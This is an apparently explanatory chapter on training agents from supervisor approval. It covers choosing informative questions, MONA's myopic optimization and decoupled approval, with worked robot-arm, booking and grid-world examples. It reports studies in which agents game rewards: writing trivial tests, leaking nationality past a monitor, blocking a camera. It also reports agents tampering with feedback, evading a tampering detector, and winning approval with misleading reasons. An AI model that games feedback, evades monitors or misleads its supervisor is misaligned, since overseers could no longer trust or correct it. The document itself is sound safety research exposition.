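H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the supervisor will say. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew what the supervisor wanted, and it is high when the supervisor finds the options hard to tell apart. So the best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the supervisor can give with confidence.

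Suppose a robot is holding an unused cup and thinks its supervisor is equally likely to want unused cups put back on the shelf or to want every cup washed once it has been out.

| Question | Chance of the first answer if unused cups go back | Chance of the first answer if every cup needs washing | Robot's uncertainty | Supervisor's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This spot on the shelf, or one 2 mm to the left? | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
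| Shelf or floor? | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
| Shelf or sink? | 95% | 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The supervisor can only guess the answer to the first question. The second is easy, but its answer is the same under both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing from it. If the supervisor answers "shelf" to the third question, the probability that unused cups should go back on the shelf rises from 50% to 95%.

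Volume removal, an older method, gives the first and third questions the same score. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, and it selects questions that remove the most weight in total. Both questions remove half. But the first removes the same share from each hypothesis, so they remain equally likely, while the third removes weight almost entirely from one of them. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is the best choice under this criterion. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually fails to find it.

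The robot can distinguish the two hypotheses by asking about the shelf and the sink only if it has actions for both. A robot that chooses motor commands could eventually put the cup in either place, but it can only ask about one command at a time. Suppose two commands differ in worth by 0.008 units, as in the earlier example of the logistic model, and the hypotheses disagree about which is better. Each answer then provides about 0.00001 bits, so the robot would need at least 60,000 such answers to learn as much as it would from one answer about the shelf and the sink.

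Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in a driving simulation and a throwing simulation, each with 15 participants, and on a real robot with 12. Each participant compared 30 pairs of movements, 15 chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each pair. In all three settings, participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the final behaviour the robot learned from them. The movements were longer than single commands, and the researchers had chosen in advance which of their features could matter.

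Bıyık and colleagues also tested an "about equal" option with simulated users. Under their model, a supervisor comparing two actions that differ by 2 units chooses the better one 73% of the time, the worse one 5% of the time and "about equal" otherwise. Without the option, the supervisor chooses the worse one 12% of the time. The option reduced wrong answers, and the robot can learn from an "about equal" answer that the two actions are of similar worth, whereas Xiao and colleagues discard their "not sure" label.

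The method can also determine when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain, and the robot stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. In the cup example, the first question about the shelf and the sink is worth 0.71 bits. If the robot could ask it again and get an independent answer, the second question would be worth 0.17 bits, and a third 0.01 bits if the first two answers agreed. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot would stop after two matching answers.

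These calculations depend on the model of the supervisor. If the supervisor mistakes a picture of the sink for a picture of the draining board, they may answer confidently and push the robot towards the wrong hypothesis. Choosing questions actively doesn't always help in practice. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which the predictions of several reward models differed, as a rough substitute for information gain, and found that in some tasks the agent did worse than it did with randomly chosen questions.

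### Reasons and assistants

The supervisor can't answer even a well-chosen question without the relevant facts. For example, a cup with a little coffee in it looks clean from the side. The robot could include a reason in its proposal, such as "Put this cup in the sink, because there is coffee in it." The supervisor could then check the image from another camera and approve the action with more confidence.

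Christiano included this kind of help in a more concrete version of his approval-directed agents. The agent takes most actions without review but occasionally submits one to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. Before scoring it, the operator consults automated assistants that work on the same principle and look for faults in the proposal. An assistant might point out that the sink is full or that a guest is still drinking from the cup. Uesato and colleagues mention two related ideas: amplification, in which the agent itself assists the supervisor, and debate, which structures the task to make the supervisor's job as easy as possible.

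Structured actions also make it easier to explain a proposal and to find faults in it. Christiano thought it was much easier to train a drone to fly well than to build a system that could explain to a person why a particular motor action was right for the situation. By contrast, the explanation "pick up this cup first, because it is close to the edge" is short and refers to something the supervisor can see.

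However, an agent that learns from approval also learns to give whatever reasons increase approval, whether or not they are true. Suppose half of its proposals are good, and giving reasons raises the supervisor's approval rate from 80% to 95% for good proposals and from 40% to 75% for bad ones. Overall approval rises from 60% to 85%, and the supervisor may feel better informed. But each decision now provides only 0.06 bits of information about whether the proposal was good, down from 0.12.

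This could happen even if no individual reason is false. Metz and colleagues report that people who judge language models tend to favour answers that are longer or sound more expert. An agent could exploit the same bias by giving long, technical explanations for its actions.

The assistants are Christiano's main defence. If the agent gives a misleading reason, another system can rebut it before the operator decides. This could work against deception, but not if the agent threatens the operator, or attacks the computer and records a high score before the operator consults anyone. The assistants might also mislead the operator. Christiano had earlier suggested passing their output through a slightly less capable filter, but he dropped the idea because the assistants might find ways to communicate with the filter, so its limited abilities would not guarantee anything.

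Uesato and colleagues showed in an experiment that an agent can learn to evade an automatic check. They trained a detector to recognise when an agent in a simulated room was tampering with its feedback. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. Another agent, trained with the detector in place, eventually learned to tamper a little at a time, and in 46% of attempts it tampered without setting off the detector. A fixed fault-finder could fail in the same way, although it would check for misleading reasons rather than tampering.

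The designer can also restrict reasons to claims the supervisor can check, such as "there is coffee in the cup", and require the agent to mark the evidence on an image. This excludes some good reasons, such as the prediction "the guest will want this cup again", which can't be checked in advance. To find out whether reasons help, the designer could mix in proposals from a simulator, where the outcome is known, and measure separately how often supervisors approve good and bad proposals.

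If reading a reason and an objection increases the time per judgement from 5 seconds to 20, the supervisor will need 133 minutes instead of 33 to review a hundred attempts by the robot arm, with four decisions each. Reviewing only one decision in 20, as in Christiano's scheme, would reduce this to about seven minutes, but the agent would have only 20 judgements to learn from.

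## How large an action may be

Asking for fewer judgements, each covering more of the agent's behaviour, can give the supervisor more time for each one. Larger actions are also easier to understand and tend to differ more in value. But more can go wrong inside a large action without the supervisor seeing it. For example, the robot arm could break a bottle on its way to an approved hand location. If one judgement covers the whole attempt, the arm can produce the result in any way that earns a high score.

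This matters for reward hacking, in which an agent earns high feedback through behaviour the designer does not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward hacking by the number of steps it takes. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high score, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a robot arm might push a box in front of the camera that watches the floor and then sweep the cups off the table, so that the table is clear and the camera shows nothing wrong.

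The same trick can be single-step or multi-step, depending on the action space. It takes two steps if pushing the box and sweeping the cups are separate actions, but only one if the supervisor judges "clear the table" as a whole. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method intended to prevent multi-step tricks, even those the supervisor would not recognise.

### What MONA optimizes

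Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the immediate one. If pushing a box leads to a high reward ten steps later, training makes the push more likely, even if nobody understands why it worked.

MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds the supervisor's approval. In state s_i, the agent looks for the action a_i that maximizes

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The agent still carries out complete attempts during training. The training program then splits each attempt into single steps and adjusts each action using only that step's score. The supervisor must give the approval without looking at how the attempt turned out.

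Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show why this removes the incentive for multi-step hacking. An agent has an incentive to control anything that its action can affect and that in turn affects what training maximizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this includes every later state and reward. In MONA, later rewards do not count towards the score for the present action, so the agent gains nothing by trying to influence them. It still has an incentive to influence the present approval, for instance by making an action look better than it is.

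MONA therefore does not prevent hacking within a step. If "clear the table" is a single action, its score covers both the box and the cups, and training reinforces whatever combination of movements earned that score. If one step covers the whole attempt, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacking. The first step of a hack may look good for an unrelated reason, and a language model may have acquired its own goals earlier in training. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA training does not encourage the agent to look for such hacks.

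The drawback is that the agent also can't learn good plans whose point the supervisor doesn't see. For example, Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA would have found move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and turned out to be brilliant. Daniel Filan, who interviewed their co-author David Lindner in 2025, was less sure that such an agent would have missed it, because commentators on the match seemed to make sense of the move once they had seen it.

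An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its supervisor. Suppose approval is the return an expert could expect after taking over from the agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then does at least as well as the expert, because in every state it can choose the best action to take before the expert would take over.

### Easy tests and biased loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks for the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each task had two steps. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the second step influenced the first.

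In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was based on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. Because the model, Gemini, was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

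The reward for the tests had one tenth the weight of the reward for the code. The following numbers are invented and omit a penalty for long code, but they show how the incentives differ.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because it compares the totals. When MONA trains the first step, it compares 0.09 with 0.08 and so favours thorough tests.

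The results followed this pattern over ten training runs with each method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write simple tests and code that passed them, but the code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on the separate tests.

In the invented example, MONA works because thorough tests score slightly higher than trivial ones. If both scored the same, MONA would not favour either. When Filan raised this point, Lindner said the scoring model had probably favoured more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA probably needed a supervisor who rated trivial tests slightly lower, but the supervisor did not have to recognise the hack.

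The model also found a hack that fits into the second step. It sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA does not protect against this, so the researchers relied on the penalty for long code.

In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers generated the applications so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while their finances predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at it. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

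0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than this and received almost no penalties from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's performance fell sharply, so its summaries must have carried information about nationality that the monitor missed. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

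Lindner suspects this success was partly due to limited training. A summary may accidentally contain traces of nationality. With stronger training, the model might learn to use those traces in the second step. MONA would not prevent that, because using them takes only one step.

### Looking more than one step ahead

A designer doesn't have to choose between one step and the whole attempt. Farquhar and colleagues also describe M-step optimization, in which the agent maximizes

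E[r^I(s_i, a_i) + γ·r^I(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + … + γ^M·r^I(s_{i+M}, a_{i+M})] + r^A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1}).

Here E is the average over possible futures. The agent counts actual rewards up to M steps ahead and relies on approval for everything after that. M-step optimization gives no weight to rewards beyond this horizon, whereas a discount factor above zero always gives them some weight.

One experiment tested different horizons in a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and the camera ends the attempt when it sees one go in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first.

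Suppose an agent needs 5 moves to deliver one box, and 20 to block the camera and deliver both. Delivering one box is then worth about 0.95, and the hack is worth about 1.80. Without approval, the agent's behaviour depends on how far ahead it looks.

| Horizon | Rewards the agent can plan for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 moves | none | fails to deliver a box |
| 5 to 19 moves | one box | delivers one box |
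| 20 moves or more | both boxes | blocks the camera and delivers both |

The move counts are invented, but the experiment showed the same trade-off. A horizon of 1 meant MONA, and a horizon of 50, the maximum length of an attempt, meant ordinary reinforcement learning. The program derived approval from a policy that delivers a single box, and added it to the reward at every step instead of only at the end. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1 and learned to block the camera when the horizon was long. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which brought it closer to the range where it hacked. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

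They also made the hack harder by using translucent boxes, so the agent needed up to three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it started hacking. In a real task, the designer doesn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes and has to guess cautiously.

In another test, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera. After training with MONA, it delivered a single box instead. This is evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives, since an agent that starts out hacking has already discovered the hack.

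An agent with a longer horizon does not always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes another path and earns −91. They therefore treat the link between horizon, performance and reward hacking as a rule of thumb.

### Two rules for the size of a step

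Farquhar and colleagues say the designer should shrink each step to the largest unit that the supervisor can evaluate accurately, and keep it safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Many tasks have a natural unit to start from, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Long steps may be safe for a weak agent, but a much more capable one could do more damage in the same number of clicks.

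Similarly to Filan, Lindner would choose the largest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. For example, one might let an agent work on a research task for an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

A step can also be too small. Rohin Shah, another MONA author, said that if MONA were applied to a computer-using agent whose actions are each about the size of a click, the judged step should cover perhaps 100 actions. The agent would see a new screen after each click and could react to it, so training within those 100 clicks would work like ordinary reinforcement learning.

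Suppose somebody asks an agent to book a restaurant table for four on Friday at seven, and the booking takes 60 clicks and key presses. The restaurant replies to each request after an hour and charges $25 a person if nobody turns up. The supervisor takes five seconds to make each judgement.

| Judged step | Judgements and time | What the supervisor can see | What the supervisor can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
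| One click or key press | 60, or 5 minutes | which button or key the agent pressed | often, whether it helped, because that depends on the next clicks |
| "Open the booking page" and similar steps | about 6, or 30 seconds | which restaurant and page the agent chose | which links it followed and what it agreed to on the way |
| "Book a table" | 1, or 5 seconds | the restaurant, the time and the confirmation | what else the agent did to get the confirmation |

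Mistakenly approving a single click usually does little harm. Shah imagines a supervisor who carelessly approves a click on the "Menu" link. The agent should then go back, and the supervisor can approve that. A few clicks, such as the one that confirms a payment, can do more harm.

If the proposed action is "Open the booking page", the supervisor can compare meaningful alternatives, such as this restaurant or another one. The agent might still accept a marketing agreement on the way to the page, but it can't complete a booking before the supervisor's next judgement.

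If the supervisor judges "Book a table" as a single step, the agent can hack the reward within that step. Suppose each restaurant has a 50% chance of accepting a request, and the agent earns 1 if it gets at least one confirmation. Sending requests to five restaurants at once raises its average reward from 0.5 to 0.97, but also books an average of about 1.5 unwanted tables. A supervisor who sees only one confirmation would not notice the extra bookings. MONA would not discourage this, because all five requests belong to one step. With smaller steps, the supervisor would see the agent open a second restaurant's page while the first request was pending, and could object.

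Shah would also let the supervisor see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this prevents many simple mistakes. The result of a click reveals very little about how the task will end, but the immediate result of "Book a table" is the end of the task. The supervisor would then be judging the outcome, which MONA is meant to avoid.

### When no size is acceptable

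The two rules can conflict. If the supervisor needs to see at least k_read clicks together to judge them accurately, and the agent can do unacceptable harm in k_harm clicks, an acceptable step of k clicks must satisfy

k_read ≤ k < k_harm.

If k_harm is no larger than k_read, no step size is acceptable. Suppose an agent manages a company's bank account, and the supervisor has to see about ten clicks to understand what it is doing, but a single click can send a large payment to the wrong person. A ten-click step is then too large to be safe, and the supervisor can't judge a smaller one. The robot arm has the same problem if the supervisor needs to see several seconds of movement to judge it but the hand can injure someone in half a second.

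The designer can sometimes create an acceptable size by making k_harm larger, for example with a spending limit, a delay during which the bank can cancel payments, or a lower maximum speed for the arm. Steps can also differ in length. An agent could fill in a payment form in one step and then stop for a separate judgement before it presses "Send". This works if the designer knows which clicks are irreversible.

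Helping the supervisor can also widen the range of workable action sizes. A screenshot that labels the button and shows the amount may let the supervisor understand a single click. Lindner expects to combine MONA with amplified oversight, in which AI systems help the supervisor evaluate the agent, and this could help the supervisor judge longer steps accurately. But it would not make longer steps less harmful, so the harm limit would still apply.

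### Does foresight bring the incentive back?

Richard Ngo objected to myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. He argued that an agent can learn to do useful things only if its supervisor predicts what its actions will lead to. If the supervisor's approval takes all later consequences into account, a myopic agent has the same incentives as an agent that plans for those consequences itself.

Ngo also shows that every approval function A(s, a) has a long-horizon equivalent. It is the highest achievable Q-value for the reward

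R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ·max A(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. An agent that plans ahead to maximize this reward has the same best policy as a myopic agent that maximizes A.

A proof in MONA's appendix supports his point. If approval equals the return that the best policy could earn from the next state onwards, MONA finds the policy with the highest total reward. In the camera world, where the reward is wrong, that policy blocks the camera.

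Ngo describes an agent that writes a bestselling novel and submits one paragraph at a time for approval. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the book will contain propaganda, imagining it may sway the supervisor into approving the paragraph that leads up to it. Ngo argues that a supervisor who can't imagine the book in enough detail to be swayed also can't give useful approval to good plans that depend on similar detail, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

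In the interview with Filan, Lindner accepted that the best policy under approval could still involve a multi-step hack, but argued that training is much less likely to find it. Training changes an agent gradually, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the later reward reinforces the first step of a hack, however strange that step looked. With MONA, the first step becomes more likely only if the supervisor prefers it to the alternatives. Lindner expects that such steps will usually look odd and so score lower than ordinary progress on the task.

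Filan pointed out that this depends on how much the supervisor foresees. Suppose an agent proposes to set up a company that will make its profits by fraud. A supervisor who foresees neither the profits nor the fraud has no reason to approve, and one who foresees both will refuse. The danger arises when the supervisor correctly predicts the profits but not the fraud. Lindner thought this case less likely than the other two, but agreed that it could occur if the supervisor relied on a prediction market.

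Shah had answered Ngo differently in 2020. He wrote that a small error in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour score highly, whereas a small error in approval probably won't, because the supervisor would object to the individual actions. Ngo replied that a supervisor who notices bad behaviour could also reduce the reward for it. They eventually traced their disagreement to how people judge actions. Ngo thinks a supervisor of a highly capable agent will mostly have to predict outcomes and rate them. Shah thinks people often rely on habits and rules instead, and that a supervisor with enough help could remain more capable than the agent.

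The language model experiments don't settle this, because the approval in them was hardly based on predictions of later steps. One model checked whether tests were correct and another looked for references to nationality, but neither predicted how the second step would turn out. In the camera world, the approval was based on such predictions, but it came from a policy that already assigned value to only one box, so the approval could not be mistaken in the way that worries Ngo.

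### How the supervisor arrives at approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, which they order roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The supervisor predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | The agent can only learn plans the supervisor could complete |
| The supervisor predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The supervisor may misjudge it |
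| A more capable predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | It may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The supervisor finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can steer the supervisor into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning, except for anything the simulator leaves out |
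| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because it asks less of the supervisor than the first.

In a version of the fourth method tested on the loan task, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent still looked only one step ahead and could not coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. Looking only one step ahead was therefore not enough to prevent this once approval depended on the outcome.

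In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) compared accurate approval in the camera world with noisy approval, deliberately wrong approval, and approval from simple classifiers trained on sample attempts. One classifier estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two. In some versions, Heath also calibrated the classifiers so that their probabilities better matched how often each outcome occurred.

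| Training | Intended behaviour | Hacking | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | about 1 million |
| MONA with accurate approval | 99.9% | 0% | about 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from long training runs whose data accompanied the original paper. Heath ran only the experiment in the last row. In about 88% of attempts, his agent neither hacked nor did what the designer wanted, so the absence of hacking may just mean that it had learned very little. Heath acknowledges this and notes that longer training might lead to better performance or to hacking.

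Most of his configurations had only one run, with horizons of one or four moves. He did not test approval based on simulated outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to remove more of the safety benefit. Training his classifiers also requires someone to label which attempts are hacks. Many supervisors couldn't do this, and MONA is meant for cases in which the supervisor can't tell.

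## Rating actions that are not carried out

An agent trained with MONA gains nothing by preparing a trick for later, but it can still gain from an action that changes that action's rating. Suppose the robot arm's supervisor enters scores using a console on the table, and a loose dial on the console sets an amount that is added to each score. The supervisor gives 0.9 for picking up a cup and 0.2 for sliding it to the tray, because a sliding cup may tip over. But sliding also knocks the dial, which adds 5 to the next score the computer records. The agent receives 5.2 for sliding and 0.9 for picking up, so it learns to slide.

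More careful judgement would not have helped, because the supervisor judged both actions correctly. An agent can also tamper with the person instead of the equipment. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it makes the user dependent on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), there is already evidence that frontier AI systems can carry out weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios.

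### Two actions from the same policy

In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues propose, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, the query action k. It learns only from the score for k. If the arm is equally likely to pick up or slide, the four combinations of a and k are equally likely.

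| Carried out (a) | Asked about (k) | Supervisor's score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | Pick up | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pick up | Slide | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slide | Pick up | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Slide | Slide | 0.2 | 5.2 |

The recorded scores average 3.4 for picking up and 2.7 for sliding. Both averages are 2.5 too high, so the difference between them is still correct at 0.7, and the agent learns to pick up.

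The two draws sometimes produce the same action, and the designer has to keep the steps where this happens. Dropping them would make picking up average 5.9 and sliding 0.2. This would be harmless here, but if the dial subtracted 5 instead of adding it, picking up would average −4.1 and the agent would learn to slide.

Christiano's approval-directed agents could already ask about an action other than the one they carried out. Uesato and colleagues also require both actions to be drawn independently from the same policy, and prove that this removes one kind of corruption.

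### Why the corruption cancels

Let c(s′) be the amount added to the score when the executed action leads to state s′. The agent then receives

d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′).

Policy-gradient methods learn by adjusting the policy's numerical settings, θ. After each score, the decoupled version makes the update

θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇log π(k | s).

Here π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely, and α sets the size of the change. The average of d̃ · ∇log π(k | s) is

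E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) · ∇log π(k | s)].

The next state depends on a but not on k, and the agent drew a and k independently. The second term is therefore equal to E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)], and its second factor is zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) · ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The last steps hold because the action probabilities sum to 1 for every θ. Only the first term remains, which is the average update the agent would have made with honest scores. With ordinary approval, k and a are the same action, so c(s′) depends on k and the second term does not vanish.

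The proof concerns averages, and single updates can be much noisier. If one number θ sets the odds of sliding versus picking up, the variance of the update in the example is about 51 times what it would be with honest scores. The agent would need about 51 times as many scores to average out the noise as well, which matters if a person has to supply them. The noise shrinks once the agent slides less often.

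Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, in which the agent estimates a value for each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Drawing the executed and queried actions independently is not quite enough there, because while a tampering action has the highest estimate, the agent is likely both to carry it out and to ask about it. During training, queries about tampering therefore coincide with inflated scores too often. They correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent seldom asks about. In a test with two actions and 100 runs of each method, the right action had the higher estimate more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with this correction, in 15 runs without it, and in none without decoupling.

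### Apples and movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, the platform for the main experiment, so that an agent could physically interfere with its feedback. In REALab's simulated three-dimensional rooms, the current score is the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

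In the Unlock Door task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each small apple it collects in a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the attempt, so the agent should gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an attempt as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

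| Agent | Attempts with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, because its rewards did not pass through them. It still disturbed them in 6% of attempts, presumably by accident. Decoupled policy gradients reduced tampering to the same rate.

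Most of the fall in tampering from 78% came before decoupling. The standard agent learned from rewards and planned ahead, whereas the approval agents were myopic. The standard agent also used Q-learning, so the approval agent in the second row is a fairer comparison than the one that used policy gradients. Each approval result is an average over two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs and mean returns by less than 1, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real, but the returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to tell apart.

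The approval agents tampered only when they came across a block on their way to the apples. Because they looked only one step ahead, they had no incentive to go and find a block, but an agent next to one could still raise its next score by throwing it. Decoupling removes this second incentive.

In another task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling did not reduce tampering. All the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of attempts, and policy gradients had a slightly higher return without decoupling (14.4) than with it (13.7). The approval in this task came from a network that had learned to avoid tampering, which may have been enough to steer the agents away from the blocks. The network in Unlock Door did not account for tampering.

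Using a network in place of a human supervisor let the agents train for about 100 million steps, though many stopped improving much earlier. A person taking five seconds per judgement would need almost 16 years without a break to rate that many actions.

### Tampering inside one large action

As with MONA, looking one step ahead offers less protection when each step is large. Suppose the console is 50 cm from the hand, which moves at 20 cm a second. An arm that chooses motor commands needs 125 of them to reach the console, and only the last one knocks the dial. The first 124 get no extra reward, so a myopic agent has no reason to head for the console unless the supervisor approves of moves in that direction. If the arm instead chooses "slide the cup to the tray", that one action includes both the journey and the knock, and its inflated score rewards both.

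Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to involve high-level actions, so they see this risk as a reason to decouple. Decoupling works the same way however many commands the action contains, because the proof treats the whole sequence as one action a.

Decoupling does not discourage tampering, however. If sliding were the best way to move a cup, the agent would learn to slide and would knock the dial every time. The supervisor could prevent this by giving sliding a lower score, but would first have to know about the dial. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining decoupling with a tampering detector, so that the agent loses reward when the detector catches tampering and gains nothing when the detector misses it. In their experiment with the detector alone, the agent learned to evade it and tampered in 84% of attempts.

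Decoupling the choice of goals also leaves the low-level controller unprotected, because the controller still learns from the results of its own commands. If a camera measures the distance to the goal, the controller may gain by blocking the camera.

A supervisor can also avoid the problem by scoring each proposed action before the agent carries it out, so that the action can't affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues describe this scheme to explain decoupling but call it impractical. Decoupled approval has a similar effect and lets the agent carry on while the supervisor answers later. But waiting is a much smaller burden when the arm makes four decisions per attempt than when it makes a thousand, so scoring proposals first may be good enough for an agent with large actions.

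### Imagining what would have happened

Decoupling makes the supervisor's task harder. Ordinary approval lets the supervisor watch what the arm does before giving a score. When approval is decoupled, the arm has often done something other than the query action, so the supervisor has to imagine the query action's result, as Uesato and colleagues point out.

Suppose the arm applies one set of seven torques and the supervisor has to score a different set. The video shows only what followed from the first set, so the supervisor would need to work out how the second set would have moved the arm in a fiftieth of a second, and what the agent would have done next.

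Suppose the arm puts a cup in the sink, and the query is "put the cup on the shelf". Most people can picture the cup on the shelf, and they can see whether there is room for it and whether the cup is dirty. They can't see whether the arm would have hit a bottle on the way, but experience watching the arm helps them judge this. Both actions come from the same policy, so the arm also carries out the kinds of action that the supervisor has to score. With a menu of five skills, the supervisor would soon have seen each one several times, whereas an exact set of torques may never come up twice.

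Decoupling therefore probably reduces accuracy less with high-level actions than with motor commands. This is an inference from how the two tasks differ, and Uesato and colleagues did not test it.

The loss might still be large. If having to imagine the results halves β in the logistic model, a supervisor who would otherwise pick the better of two actions 88% of the time picks it only 73% of the time. Software developers who approve commands before they run can also miss obvious dangers. Willison quotes a vendor's study in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, though they were answering permission prompts, not training an agent.

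### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that an executed action adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. A knocked dial fits this assumption, but many real forms of influence do not. If sliding jammed the console so that it recorded 10 for everything, the scores from those steps would contain no information. If every action did this, no method could learn from the scores.

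A more serious problem is what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings only of themselves. Suppose the arm plays a message in praise of sliding whenever it slides a cup, and the message adds 5 to the next score only if the query is about sliding. If the agent slides with probability p, the average recorded score for sliding is

0.2 + 5p.

Picking up always scores 0.9, so sliding looks better whenever p is above 0.14. An agent that starts by sliding half the time will learn to slide more. If it starts at 10%, the average update still favours picking up, and the message loses influence as sliding becomes rarer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that, in general, decoupling still works if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it. They think the assumption fails in the REALab tasks, so the low tampering rates there do not follow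 from the theorem.

The personal assistant could cause either kind of corruption. If the games put the user in a better mood and all ratings rise by the same amount, the effect cancels out. If the user comes to like games in particular, they will rate suggestions to play games higher than before, and decoupling does not correct this.

The wording of a query can also influence the supervisor. If the agent proposes "slide the cup, as professional waiters do", the flattering comparison is part of k and raises the score regardless of what the arm is doing. MONA has the same weakness.

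Decoupling also does not correct the supervisor's honest mistakes. It guarantees that the agent will learn what the supervisor approves of, so if the supervisor wrongly believes that sliding is safe, the agent will learn to slide. Even with accurate approval, the theory does not establish how a neural network will behave in situations it did not encounter in training. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper after training, even if well-designed checks prevented tampering during training.

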